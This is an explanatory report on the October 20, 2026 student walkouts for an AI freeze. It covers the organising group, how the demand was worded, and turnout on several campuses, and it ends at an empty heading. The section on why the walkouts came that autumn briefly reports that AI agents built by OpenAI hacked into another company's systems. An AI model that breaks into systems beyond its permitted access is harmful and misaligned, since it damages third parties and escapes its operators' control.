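# The college student walkouts for an AI freeze on October 20, 2026

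## Who called the October 20 walkouts and what they demanded

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, college students in the Boston area, Colorado, Florida, New York and other parts of the United States walked out of class to call for a halt to the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Activists from outside the colleges held their own rallies. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, reported in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) that about two dozen people stood with signs outside an office of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

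KQED put the national scale at "50 U.S. cities and college campuses." That figure combines cities and campuses, and a single city such as Boston can have several campuses, so the walkouts could have spanned well under 50 cities. The figure also doesn't show how many people took part.

### Irreplaceable and its plan

Irreplaceable, a nonprofit campaign group then less than three months old, called the walkouts and sponsored them nationally. According to KQED, the group launched in August 2026, and its founders were several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. Irreplaceable does not name its founders or funders on its home page, where it calls itself "people-powered" and takes donations through ActBlue, a payment service that Democratic and progressive campaigns use. Its use of ActBlue does not show whether small donors, unions or foundations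 paid for the launch.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a deadline of January 1, 2030, for binding rules on the AI companies. In 2026, the group aims to recruit millions of people who are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and the effect of AI on children. In 2027, it intends to bring together workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders, along with labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations, to agree on a federal agenda. During the 2028 presidential election, supporters will press every politician for an answer on AI. In 2029, they will push the new president and Congress to pass a law within the first hundred days.

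Politicians would have to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028. Irreplaceable explains the three terms on its home page. A say means that ordinary Americans decide how and where AI gets used. A stake means an economy that works for everyone, not only for AI companies and their executives. The slowdown covers only AI systems that pose existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival.

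The word "freeze" does not appear in the plan, and on the plan's timeline even the slowdown becomes law in 2029 at the earliest. "Freeze AI Now" is a blunter and more urgent demand. The petition for it dates from September 2026, about a month after the launch. Judging by the dates, the events of that month probably pushed the group toward this demand.

Irreplaceable's reasons for protesting were broad from the start. On its home page, the group says executives in Northern California are trying to write the future of civilization while AI takes jobs, makes children less safe and raises electricity bills. *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the group's web page for the protest, lists four things that supporters refused to sacrifice to the industry's profits: "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives." Careers are a concern for students and workers, backyards for people who live near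 data centers, and privacy for anyone worried about surveillance. "Lives" refers to the possibility that AI could kill everyone. The group also writes on its home page that it looks forward to AI that widens human creativity, speeds up science and benefits everybody, so it does not reject the technology itself.

### Why the call came in the autumn of 2026

News from that summer explains the timing of the walkouts. In July, swarms of AI agents built by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself.) In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, the legal scholar and commentator Barrett (2026) counts the hack among the reasons the public mood had turned grim.

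AI had also begun to speed up its own improvement, or its makers thought it soon might. Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that makes the Claude models, had published research that summer on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company concluded that society needed tools for deliberately pacing development. It said so in July when it endorsed an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, as the blogger thezvi recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the letter.

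Less than four weeks before the walkouts, the journalist Lovely (2026) noted in *Freeze AI!*, published in *The Nation*, that ChatGPT had spread faster than any earlier consumer software and that Anthropic's revenue had grown faster than that of any other company of its size.

In September, Anthropic reported that criminals and groups backed by foreign states were using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. A few days earlier, a former employee had claimed that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. Barrett describes an ordinary meeting with a congresswoman in suburban New Jersey on September 12, where his neighbors asked about machines that improve themselves and take over the world. Amodei published a long essay the same day in favor of slowing down. The next day, The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on ‘reckless’* (2026) reported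 that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk had backed his appeal.

Critics of the industry disagreed about how to treat executives who warn against their own products. Barrett advised readers not to take the apocalyptic talk at face value and called it a misdirection play. The digital rights group Fight for the Future also distrusted the executives. But its director, Evan Greer, argued in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people should believe the industry about the danger, refuse to let it regulate itself, and demand strict regulation that also holds companies accountable for harm they have already done.

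Irreplaceable made a similar argument, relying mainly on quotations from insiders. Its walkout page carried seven quotations, all from September 3 to 14. Five came from current or former employees of OpenAI or Anthropic, including Amodei and Altman. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The other two quotations came from Senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. Sanders's quotation linked to the announcement of a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

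Barrett's suspicion has some force against a page like this, which relies on statements from the people it accuses. But it fits the chief executives better than the others. Jacob Coxon, another of the seven, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so it is hard to see what he would want to distract people from.

The students' demands also differed from the executives'. Amodei wrote of slowing the pace at which companies improve their models, which would let the work continue under the companies' own direction, perhaps with some government help. Irreplaceable wanted the work to stop and the public to decide what happened next.

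### The wording of the demand

On its walkout page, Irreplaceable explained the slogan "Freeze AI Now" in one sentence, writing that the people should determine the future of AI and big tech chief executives should not. Neither the slogan nor the explanation specifies which work has to stop, which companies have to stop it, or what would allow them to start again.

Local organizers made more specific demands. A week before the walkout, a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited people to help organize it. The sign-up form, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), gives the fullest version of the demand, that AI development should be "paused until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits." Two days before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026)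 reported that Boston-area organizers were calling for a national freeze on AI development and a greater public role in deciding how companies develop the technology and how government regulates it. On the day of the walkout, KQED described a pause that would give the public and Congress time to set guardrails.

Together, these versions describe a freeze on the development of new and more capable AI. The Boston organizers complained about major technology companies, so those companies would have to stop. Congress would presumably have to make them, because nobody else could impose a national halt on private firms, and Irreplaceable's whole plan is aimed at federal legislation. No version sets a length in months or years, and the freeze would end when somebody had met a condition.

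The versions differ on the condition. At MIT it was a plan, while in KQED's account it was guardrails, which sounds like rules in force. In practice, the difference could be years. A committee can write a plan in a few weeks, but Irreplaceable's own timetable for binding federal rules runs to January 1, 2030, more than three years after the walkouts. A student who signed up for the first condition might have been surprised to get the second. The MIT wording also adds shared benefits, which is close to what Irreplaceable calls a stake. This has little to do with whether a model is safe, since a government could be satisfied about safety without having decided who gets the money.

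All of these wordings also leave open whether the freeze would cover every AI model, including a small one that a university trains for medical research, or only the largest systems. They don't specify who would judge whether the plan or the guardrails were good enough.

Some participants may not have cared much about such details. In New York State, News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported the organizers' call for a freeze alongside the students' call for stronger regulation, as though the two were much the same. Perhaps they are to a freshman who regards AI as dangerous and unregulated, but regulation can let development continue under conditions, whereas a freeze stops it first and sets the conditions afterward.

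The looseness had a precedent that the organizers knew well. Irreplaceable presented the walkout as a successor to the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s and reminded visitors to its site that a million people had filled New York's Central Park on June 12, 1982. "They walked out in 1982," the group wrote. (They marched, in fact, and on a Saturday.)

Lovely tells that story at more length and recommends it as a model for opponents of AI. It began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defense analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." She had noticed that most people stayed away from campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and asked one side to give something up alone. A freeze on all nuclear weapons by both sides was easy to understand. Local activists in western Massachusetts then put the idea on the ballot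 in three state Senate districts that Ronald Reagan carried, and it won 59 percent of the vote. Later ballot measures reached about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all passed.

Forsberg's proposal was simple, which clearly helped her, but it was also exact. It named the two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and banned all further testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver them. A reader could tell from one sentence whether a given act would break the freeze. The demand for an AI freeze was also simple, but it lacked that precision. The Boston organizers also worded it as a national demand, which makes it the kind of one-sided measure that Forsberg had tried to avoid.

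### Development and deployment

Forsberg's list included deployment, but organizers usually left it out of their demand for an AI freeze. This difference matters for much of what students complained about.

Development is the training of new, more capable AI models. A company has the model repeatedly predict missing pieces of a large collection of text, computer code, images or other data. After each round, a program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the next predictions. This takes months and a lot of computing power. The company then trains the model further on conversations and tasks, rewarding good answers, until it behaves like a useful assistant or agent. The result is a file of numbers that anyone who has it can copy.

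Deployment is the use of a model that already exists. An employer can use one to sort job applications or write software, a police department can search video with it, and a college can license a chatbot for its students. None of this requires further training. The model's owner can run it millions of times a day for years and keep selling access to new customers.

A freeze on development alone would therefore stop more capable models from arriving but leave current ones in use. It would do more for some than for others of the four things that Irreplaceable's supporters refused to give up. The danger to "lives" comes mostly from systems more powerful than today's, which a freeze would block. Careers and privacy depend a good deal on what employers and governments do with models they can already buy. A freeze would address only part of the concern about backyards, because companies use data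 centers both to train models and to run them.

It is sometimes unclear what counts as developing a new AI model. A firm can train an old model a little more for one job, such as reading insurance claims. Engineers can also build better software around a model without changing its weights, giving it a memory, a web browser or copies of itself to work with, and the result may do things the original product could not. Anyone drafting a law would have to specify which of these counts as development, and the organizers had not reached that stage.

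The students were also concerned with deployment. Irreplaceable's program calls for a say in how and where AI gets used, and KQED reported that the protesters wanted rules for usage as well as development. But the demand on the signs was the freeze, and whether it would do much for the students' more immediate worries is a separate question.

### How a new group organized a national walkout

Irreplaceable built the protest online first. An early version of its walkout page had one button for signing the petition, under the words "Sign the demand," and another for registering for October 20. The page did not list any places yet, and the group told people that it was still confirming sites and would let them know which was nearest.

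A later version dropped the two buttons and invited visitors to host a walkout through Mobilize, an event-organizing service, or to find one on a map. Students could start a local event without waiting for Irreplaceable's national office to send staff, and a group that new is unlikely to have had many.

The map showed 22 planned sites in twelve states and Washington, DC. Nineteen were campuses and three were community walkouts, in Leesburg, Georgia; New Orleans; and Portland, Maine. Massachusetts had the most, with five colleges, followed by Maryland with four. All 22 entries read "Details coming soon" and linked to the same sign-up page. The map had no sites in New York, Florida, Colorado or California, although reporters later found protesters in several of those states. Some events came together later, and a college's presence on the map does not prove that its students walked out.

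Partner organizations supplied the reach that Irreplaceable lacked. The early page named 18 of them and the later one 22. Many had existed long before the current alarm about AI and had members, mailing lists and experience of protest. National Nurses United is a union of registered nurses, and Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that dates from the 1970s. Women's March and UltraViolet campaign on women's rights, Food & Water Watch and Climate Defenders campaign on the environment, and Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow campaign among young people. A smaller number of partners had formed around AI, including Stop the AI Race, whose organizer Max Blair spoke at the rally outside OpenAI.

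Two of the partners, Campus Climate Network and the Sunrise Movement, stand out for their ties to students. Campus Climate Network connects student climate groups at universities. It was one of the four late additions, along with Generation Common Good, New York Communities for Change and the Center for Organizing. The Sunrise Movement is a youth climate organization with local groups at colleges and high schools. It lists Schools Drop ICE, a campaign about schools and the federal immigration agency, as one of its own campaigns, but the list of partners counts the two separately, so the number of independent organizations was slightly lower than 22.

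The coalition leaned heavily to the left, unlike the nuclear freeze movement that Irreplaceable held up as its model. Freeze campaigners sought support in both parties, and by Lovely's account they won over retired admirals, budget hawks and labor unions, with the Catholic bishops as their main source of moral authority. No church or veterans' group is recognizable among Irreplaceable's partners. However, the group plans to bring in faith leaders and others in 2027, so the October list may reflect whom a new organization could reach in a few weeks more than whom it wanted.

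Local sponsors did the rest of the work. The Boston sponsor, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, planned a single rally for students from several colleges.

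## The walkouts at Northeastern and other Boston-area colleges

Dozens of people rallied on the steps of the Massachusetts State House in Boston on October 20. Organizers had named seven colleges, including Northeastern University, where they hoped students would walk out and join the rally, but general news coverage of the day does not show students leaving class at any of them.

### Preparation at MIT

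Some of the organizing happened at MIT, where a workshop held a week before the walkout recruited people to help with it. The sign-up form, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, listed the session for Tuesday, October 13, from 6 to 7:30 p.m., as part of a series on influencing AI policy. The workshop covered what AI means for labor, democracy and inequality, and what people could do about it at a national level.

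Those subjects are quite different from the ones that dominated the national campaign's page, which quoted AI company employees about the end of humanity. Someone worried about wages could have gone to the Bush Room that evening and left as an organizer without having any view on extinction.

The hosts used a form to ask people whether they would join "our action network on an ongoing basis," perhaps as leaders who would plan strategy and run events. Besides undergraduates, the form had boxes for graduate students, postdocs, staff and faculty, and a space for guests from outside MIT. People could have heard about the session from posters, word of mouth or "dormspam," the mass emails that MIT students send to dormitory lists. The form does not show how many people came.

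The hosts also did not give their own name. "Our action network" resembles the name of the Massachusetts AI Action Network, which sponsored the Boston rally, and the two groups may well overlap. But activists often use the phrase, so the resemblance is weak evidence. Boston 25 News identified the Massachusetts network as the sponsor without saying who runs it or what the sponsorship involved. The network is also missing from Irreplaceable's published list of 22 partners, so it was probably a local host for the national protest and not a member of the coalition that called it.

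Professors took part in the planning too. Adame (2026), in *‘It’s a black box’*, a story for the Boston public broadcaster GBH on the day before the walkout, described it as the plan of local students and professors together. How they divided the work is unclear. Professors can do one thing for a walkout that students can't, which is to promise that nobody will lose marks for leaving. (A professor who cancels the class altogether leaves the students with nothing to walk out of.)

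### The "black box" complaint

Adame's headline opens with an unattributed quotation, "It's a black box." The speaker could be a student or a professor, and the phrase could have either of two meanings.

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. AI models are unusual black boxes because their developers can look at every one of a model's weights but cannot tell from them why the model gave one answer and not another. A company can therefore test a model on thousands of questions and still be unsure how it will behave on the next one.

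A critic of the industry might mean something simpler, that the public cannot see what the companies are doing. Outsiders often don't know what data went into a model, which tests it failed before release or what the company plans to build next. This second meaning is closer to the complaint Boston organizers made to Boston 25 News, that technology companies were moving too fast with too little public oversight. A computer scientist would be more likely to mean the first.

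A freeze would help more with the engineer's problem than with the critic's. If companies stopped training new models, researchers would have time to figure out how the existing ones work, without those models changing in the meantime. But a company could keep secrets as easily during a freeze as before one. Opening its records to the public would take a disclosure law, which Congress could pass with or without a freeze.

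### The plan for October 20

By the Sunday before the walkout, organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts. They told Boston 25 News that the students would gather outside the State House from 1 to 3 p.m., along with professors, workers and other community members.

The organizers' list was longer than the one on Irreplaceable's map, which had five colleges for all of Massachusetts. It didn't specify which of the several University of Massachusetts campuses it included. The event was for Boston-area students, which suggests the Boston campus, a few miles from the State House, rather than the largest campus, in Amherst, about 90 miles away.

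The announced plan gave the hours of the rally but no common time for leaving class, perhaps because the colleges are at such different distances from the State House. Students at Northeastern or Boston University could get there by trolley in well under an hour, and MIT and Harvard are just across the Charles River. Wellesley is a suburb about 15 miles to the west, so its students would have had to leave much earlier. Students with no class early on Tuesday afternoon could attend the rally without walking out. Attendance at the State House would therefore be a poor measure of how many people left class even if every demonstrator had been a student.

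Organizers expected the speakers to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. The list did not include surveillance or education, though the only speech from the day quoted in a news report was about education.

### Northeastern and the other campuses on the day

For Northeastern, there is no confirmed time, meeting place or head count, and no known response from the administration. WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026), dated October 20, listed the university among the colleges whose students were expected at the State House. But that item, from a radio station in Springfield, was a preview that repeated the seven colleges and five themes Boston 25 News had reported two days earlier, in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent evidence even of the plan.

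Any claim that Northeastern students walked out, or that a certain number did, currently rests on what organizers expected beforehand. Students may still have walked out. A television station would probably ignore 20 people leaving a lecture hall, and a student newspaper would be the most likely place to find a report of it.

Organizers also announced walkouts at Harvard, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts, but none has been confirmed.

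There is slightly more evidence about MIT, and it suggests that the event there was small or didn't happen. The Tech's *2026 midterms see unprecedented blue wave* (2026) is by a student reporter who covered protest and labor disputes at the institute throughout the year. In January, the reporter wrote about more than 100 students, staff and others from MIT who marched from the campus in freezing weather to join a protest in Copley Square against ICE, the federal immigration agency. In late October, the reporter covered an outdoor vote by MIT's facilities workers to authorize a strike. None of the reporter's stories up to mid-November is about the AI walkout, but a colleague may have written one, so this is only weak evidence.

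Those labor disputes may also have drawn away some of the people most likely to organize. MIT's graduate student union had been negotiating a new contract since April and had reached tentative agreement on only three of 26 proposed articles. In its own strike authorization vote that fall, 92.5 percent of 1,708 ballots were in favor. Graduate students worried about pay and job security could seek a contract from MIT through the union, while the afternoon walkout made a demand that only the federal government could meet.

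### The rally at the State House

The main account of the rally is by Ella Adams of the State House News Service, a wire service that covers Massachusetts government. The Daily Hampshire Gazette published it the next day as *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026). Adams wrote that "dozens" of people called for a freeze. No figure from the organizers is available.

Even on a generous reading of "dozens," the crowd was small. The seven colleges together enroll more than 100,000 students, and the organizers had also invited workers and local residents. More than 100 people from MIT alone had attended the January protest, which was also on a weekday. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI organizers, since immigration raids were already happening and opponents of ICE had a much larger movement to draw on. The Boston rally was still probably bigger than the one outside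 OpenAI's San Francisco office that day, where KQED found about two dozen people.

Adams described a narrower demand than organizers had before the event. She wrote that the demonstrators wanted government to freeze frontier AI, which usually means the most capable models, from the handful of companies that can afford to train them. The earlier announcements had not specified whether the freeze would be limited to those models. A freeze on frontier AI alone would not cover most of the small research models that professors and students at these colleges train themselves. The word "frontier" may have been Adams's and not the demonstrators', since she put only "freeze" in quotation marks.

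Matt Bach, president of the state's largest teachers union, was the speaker who made the news. With students on either side, Bach told the crowd that "our schools are not feeding troughs for AI investors" and called for "schools, not screens" and "authentic, not artificial." The students may have come from the seven colleges, but they may also have been high school students, since a teachers union has at least as many ties to high schools.

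Bach objected to the deployment of AI, which a freeze on development would not affect. The union's remedy therefore differs from the one on the protesters' signs. In November, the Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) called on the state to bar AI from public schools and colleges until people fully understand the dangers. The union, which has 117,000 members, argued that educational technology, screen time and social media had already hurt students. It expects AI to weaken independent thinking and to hand more of students' personal data to private companies.

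The union is open about its own stake, saying that it is also fighting to protect job security and teachers' control over their classrooms. Its worries about students may still be right, but they would be more persuasive with evidence on how AI affects learning. The union also writes of the harm that AI "will cause," as though the matter were settled, yet it asks for a ban until people understand the risks. That condition for lifting the ban is at least as open-ended as the conditions for a freeze, because nobody fully understands the risks of any technology, even one that schools have used for decades.

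The union's demand did suit the place where Bach was speaking. Massachusetts legislators cannot impose a national freeze on AI companies, most of which are in California, but they can write rules for the state's public schools and colleges. The union is also working outside the legislature. Its toolkit includes model resolutions that a local school committee could use to suspend students' use of AI, model contract language for college faculty and staff, and sample information requests, with which a union formally asks an employer for facts it needs in bargaining. A faculty union could use one of these requests to find out which AI systems its college has bought and what data they collect. That would address some of the secrecy people may have in mind when they call AI a black box, and it would not require Congress to act.

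These tools would reach few of the students organizers had hoped to bring to the State House. The union's campaign concerns public education, and UMass is the only public institution among the seven. A state rule for public colleges would not bind Northeastern or the other five.

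## The walkouts in Colorado, Florida and New York

Local television reporters found students walking out at Florida A&M University in Tallahassee and at two colleges in New York, SUNY Purchase and Fordham University. But nothing yet confirms that students left class on October 20 at the Colorado School of Mines, or that anyone rallied against AI that day in Denver or Fort Collins.

None of the three confirmed colleges was on Irreplaceable's map of planned sites. Late additions like these may explain how the protest grew from 22 planned sites to the 50 cities and campuses KQED counted.

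### Colorado School of Mines

The Colorado School of Mines is a public engineering and science university in Golden, just west of Denver. No meeting place, starting time or head count has been confirmed for a walkout there on October 20, and any organizers, speakers or university response are unknown. If a few dozen students did gather, the student newspaper, the Oredigger, is the most likely to have reported it.

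Anyone looking for the event may find a different School of Mines walkout that had nothing to do with AI. Golden Today's *11AM-3PM School of Mines Student Walk-Out* announced that members of Students for a Democratic Society would leave class and meet at Parfet Park, a city park off campus. They objected to a campus debate with Alex Stein, whom they called a far-right commentator with a history of promoting violence at other colleges. Mines evidently had at least one group that knew how to call a walkout.

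Outside activists have also tried to draw Mines students into politics. In May 2025, Colorado Politics reported that a youth activism fund had wanted to put up a mural in Denver but could not get approval, so engineering students built a wall at Mines instead. Jeeva Senthilnathan, a Mines graduate who used to manage the fund's program, said the money was meant "to get engineers active on the front for Palestine."

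A protest against AI at Colorado School of Mines would differ from one at most colleges because many of the students will build AI or use it at work. Mines' *Alumni Panel Webinar* introduced four graduates who worked with AI, only one of whom had majored in computer science. That graduate was a machine learning engineer at CACI, a government contractor. Two had studied petroleum engineering; one led an AI and data science team at an oil and gas company, and the other managed "AI solutions" at an engineering firm. The fourth, a geological engineer, handled data and AI accounts at SLB, which provides services to oil companies. Their jobs show that AI has spread beyond computer science, but Mines picked them because they worked with AI, so the panel doesn't show how common such jobs are among its graduates.

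A Mines student who calls for an AI freeze may be asking for a halt to work they hope to do themselves, while a literature student is asking other people to stop working. That would make the Mines student's demand more persuasive, since people seldom campaign against their own prospects. Hoping to work on AI would also give many students there a reason to stay in class.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, though. Most of the panelists' job titles suggest that they deploy AI, for example by fitting existing models to the needs of an oil company. A freeze on development would not threaten those jobs, and it might even raise demand for engineers who can get more out of existing models. The machine learning engineer may well train new models, but probably not on the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Whether a freeze covered that work would depend on details that the organizers had not settled.

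Engineers also have some leverage that other students lack, because they can refuse to build the systems they object to. Jacob Coxon did something like this by resigning from Anthropic. Refusing works best for people the leading AI companies want to hire, and none of the four panelists worked for one.

The Colorado School of Mines was also setting up a Student Advisory Team to give students an official say in its approach to AI in education. Nominations closed six weeks before the walkout. Members would work with professors, university leaders and industry partners, partly to work out what students need "to succeed in an AI-enabled workforce." The team could influence how Mines teaches with AI, but its brief was based on the assumption that AI will keep spreading through the workplace, so the team would have been of little use to students who wanted development to stop.

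An article by Mines staff, published in Golden Today (2026) in August, introduced the professors who would champion AI on campus that year and said that engineers and scientists must be ready to work in "a world increasingly shaped by artificial intelligence." Few engineering schools would disagree. A freeze is a proposal to change how AI shapes the world, and in that sense a walkout at Mines would have challenged the university's plans as well as the AI companies'.

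### Denver and Fort Collins

Neither city has a confirmed AI protest on October 20, so it is impossible to say whether students walked off a campus or joined a rally in town. In Denver, the two could easily have overlapped, because three public colleges share a downtown campus within walking distance of the state capitol. Many students could have joined a crowd at the capitol without it being clear how many had left class, as happened in Boston.

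Colorado students had protested about AI before. In late March, the Young Democratic Socialists of America led a march at the University of Colorado Boulder against the university's contract with OpenAI. Leading Fox (2026), a writer for the student news site CU Independent, described university staff following the marchers and a lone student walking up to them at the end to shout "cancel the contract!" The group planned to demonstrate next at the university regents' April 16 meeting in Denver.

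The regents govern the university, so they could presumably have canceled the contract. This made the Boulder students' goal more achievable than the national freeze, and the students could reach the regents by bus. The walkout still drew a smaller crowd than they wanted. One organizer told Leading Fox that an "ICE Out" walkout a month earlier had been "crazy" and that the group would love to reach that level.

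*Fort Collins City Council unanimously approves data center moratorium* (Athanasiou and Sides, 2026) is an October 22 newscast from KCSU, the radio station of Colorado State University. It spent less than two minutes on campus news and more than six on local news. Its headline mentioned new members of the student government but no walkout. This is a small reason to doubt that a large walkout took place at Colorado State two days earlier, though such a short newscast leaves out a lot.

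The Fort Collins moratorium was a temporary freeze on building data centers rather than on AI models. It addressed the part of Irreplaceable's slogan about backyards, but it would do little to slow AI development, since a company that cannot build in Fort Collins can build elsewhere. Still, opponents of data centers won a unanimous vote from a body with the power to impose the moratorium, while Congress had not passed the freeze that the walkout's organizers wanted.

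### The September walkout against immigration enforcement

Six weeks before the October 20 walkouts, on Friday, September 4, Colorado high school students left class around noon to protest against ICE and the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. News From The States' *Colorado high school students participate in statewide walkout to protest ICE* (2026) reports that more than 200 high schools participated. Hundreds of students filled La Alma-Lincoln Park in Denver, where they listened to student speakers, visited local organizations' tables and marched around the neighborhood.

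The figure of 200 schools may be accurate, but reporters could not have visited that many in an afternoon to confirm it. *Students at more than 200 schools plan to walk out against ICE* (Lennon, 2026) reported it that morning as the plan, before anyone had left class. Afterward, *Colorado students across the state walk out of school* (Solomon, 2026) attributed the count to the organizers.

The number of students is even less clear. *Colorado students walk out of schools to protest ICE immigration enforcement* (2026), an NBC News report published by KYMA, said that hundreds had walked out across the state. If both figures were right, few students would have left each school, since even 900 students at 200 schools would average fewer than five per school. More likely, "hundreds" describes the crowd that reporters saw in Denver, and the statewide total was higher.

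The best-supported figure for the September ICE walkout is therefore the hundreds of people in one park. There is no Colorado figure for the October walkout. The ICE walkout was almost certainly bigger, though it is unclear by how much, since several news organizations covered it and a protest of that size against AI would have been hard to miss.

The two protests also drew on different groups. Colorado has far more high schools than colleges, and a high school student who leaves at noon is visibly breaking a rule, while a college student can skip a lecture or may have no class at that hour. ICE was a more immediate threat to many families than AI was. But the Boulder organizer had noticed the same gap in the spring among students at a single university, so the difference between high schools and colleges can't fully explain it.

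However, protests connected to AI drew hundreds of students in the region a week after the national walkout. On October 27, students left class at the University of New Mexico in Albuquerque and the New Mexico School for the Arts in Santa Fe, some in Halloween costumes. They joined protests against data centers, pipelines and fossil fuel projects, according to KUNM's *Students walk out of class to protest data centers* (2026). The Santa Fe students marched to the state capitol.

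The crowd from those two schools was apparently larger than the "dozens" at the Boston rally, which had invited students from seven colleges. One reason may be that data centers and pipelines are in specific places, and people who live nearby can picture them. The New Mexico protests also brought together several causes, so some of the students may have come to protest the pipelines and had no strong feelings about AI.

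### Florida A&M University

Students at Florida A&M University joined the national walkout. White (2026), in *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*, reported for the Tallahassee television station WTXL that they called for a pause on AI and were worried about surveillance, privacy and future job opportunities. There is no confirmed head count and no known response from the university.

WTXL filed the story under the keyword "Dream Defenders," a Florida racial justice group that young activists founded after the killing of Trayvon Martin in 2012. The group may have helped organize the walkout or sent a speaker, but the keyword alone doesn't establish either. Dream Defenders was not among Irreplaceable's 22 national partners. If it took part, its role would resemble that of the Massachusetts AI Action Network.

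Florida founded FAMU, a historically Black university, in 1887, when the state kept Black students out of its white colleges. FAMU students have a long record of protest. In 1956, two of them refused to give up their seats on a city bus, and their arrest set off the Tallahassee bus boycott.

Students at any college might have the worries that White reported, and no one at the walkout is known to have connected those worries to FAMU's history. But surveillance had a particular meaning at FAMU because the university had signed a 287(g) agreement. These agreements, named after a section of federal immigration law, let ICE authorize local police officers to do some of its work. Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities, reported that students had been criticizing administrators over the agreement for months.

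Three days after the AI walkout, McMorris (2026) reported in *FAMU Students Protest Campus Police Partnership With ICE* that student organizers were planning a protest at homecoming to demand that campus police end the partnership. It is unknown whether the same students organized both protests. The causes overlapped nationally, since Schools Drop ICE was one of Irreplaceable's partners. A FAMU student who already distrusted the campus police would have had good reason to ask who could see the data an AI system collects. But a freeze on AI was neither necessary nor sufficient to end the university's agreement with ICE.

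The students also had reasons to distrust the people bringing AI to campus. FAMU's president, Marva Johnson, is an ally of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Capital B reported that tensions had been high since her selection in May 2025. The university had merged Africana studies with other majors and cut a fine arts degree. Students suspected that these changes were meant to comply with the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programs, while the university attributed them at least partly to low enrollment.

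Johnson was also promoting AI. In December 2025, she hosted a forum on the subject, and *FAMU Accelerates AI Strategy During President's Panel at Campus Innovation Forum* (Flete, 2025), published on the university's news site, described FAMU as "moving swiftly" to embed AI in classrooms, research and student life. Some students may have resented seeing Africana studies shrink while AI expanded. That concern would be tied directly to the university's history, but this is only a guess.

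Protesting at a public university in Florida could also carry some risk. *A Florida university is being sued for disciplining students* (Bustos and Rivero, 2026) reported in August on a lawsuit against Florida International University in Miami, which had punished seven students for joining a silent demonstration against ICE that March. FAMU is not known to have punished anyone over the AI walkout. Still, students there who followed the Miami case might have hesitated to join, so a small crowd would not necessarily have meant that few students agreed with the protest.

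### SUNY Purchase and Fordham University

The only campus walkout with even a rough head count was at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City that is best known for the arts. News 12 reported that day that dozens of students from different majors took part. The college has a few thousand students, so dozens would be about 1% or 2% of them, a modest share but much larger than the share of Boston-area students who could have been at the State House.

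Ryan Dolinsky, a senior at Purchase who studies math, computer science and social sciences, has more in common with students at Mines than with Purchase's actors and dancers. Dolinsky feared that AI would replace the entry-level coding jobs graduates usually apply for. A student with technical skills might therefore support a freeze to protect their own chance at a first job. If many students at Mines shared this fear, there would be less reason to expect them to stay in class.

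Fordham, a private Jesuit university, is several times the size of Purchase. News 12 confirmed that Fordham students walked out and quoted a freshman, Quincy Aust, but didn't say how many took part or whether they gathered at the main campus in the Bronx. The walkout could have been larger or smaller than the one at Purchase. The report came from the channel's edition for Westchester County, where Purchase is, which may be why that college got more attention.

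| Place | What happened on October 20 | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado School of Mines | Unconfirmed | Unknown | None |
| Denver | Unconfirmed; campus walkout or city rally unknown | Unknown | None |
| Fort Collins | Unconfirmed; campus walkout or city rally unknown | Unknown | None |
| Florida A&M University | Students joined the walkout | Unknown | White |
| SUNY Purchase | Students walked out | Dozens | News 12 |
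| Fordham University | Students walked out | Unknown | News 12 |

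## The worry about jobs after graduation

Ryan Dolinsky, the SUNY Purchase senior who feared for entry-level coding jobs, seems to be the only walkout participant whom reporters named as being worried about work. Dolinsky was getting ready to graduate, but News 12 only paraphrased the remark, so it is unclear whether Dolinsky had already had trouble finding work or expected to.

At Florida A&M, White did not name the students who were worried about future job opportunities or give their fields. Organizers in Boston had told Boston 25 News to expect speeches about jobs, but no published account quotes a student there on the subject. The teachers union at the rally was also worried about job security, but for teachers who already had jobs.

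Many people of the students' age share the fear. In a Quinnipiac poll that Fortune (2026) cited in May, 81 percent of Generation Z, born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, believed AI would reduce job opportunities. No other generation was as pessimistic. That spring, graduating students booed commencement speakers who praised AI, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt at the University of Arizona. At Marquette University, where students had petitioned for a different speaker, Sami Wargo, a new digital media graduate, called the choice of an AI expert "a little bit tone deaf" (Fortune, 2026).

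### How AI could close off first jobs

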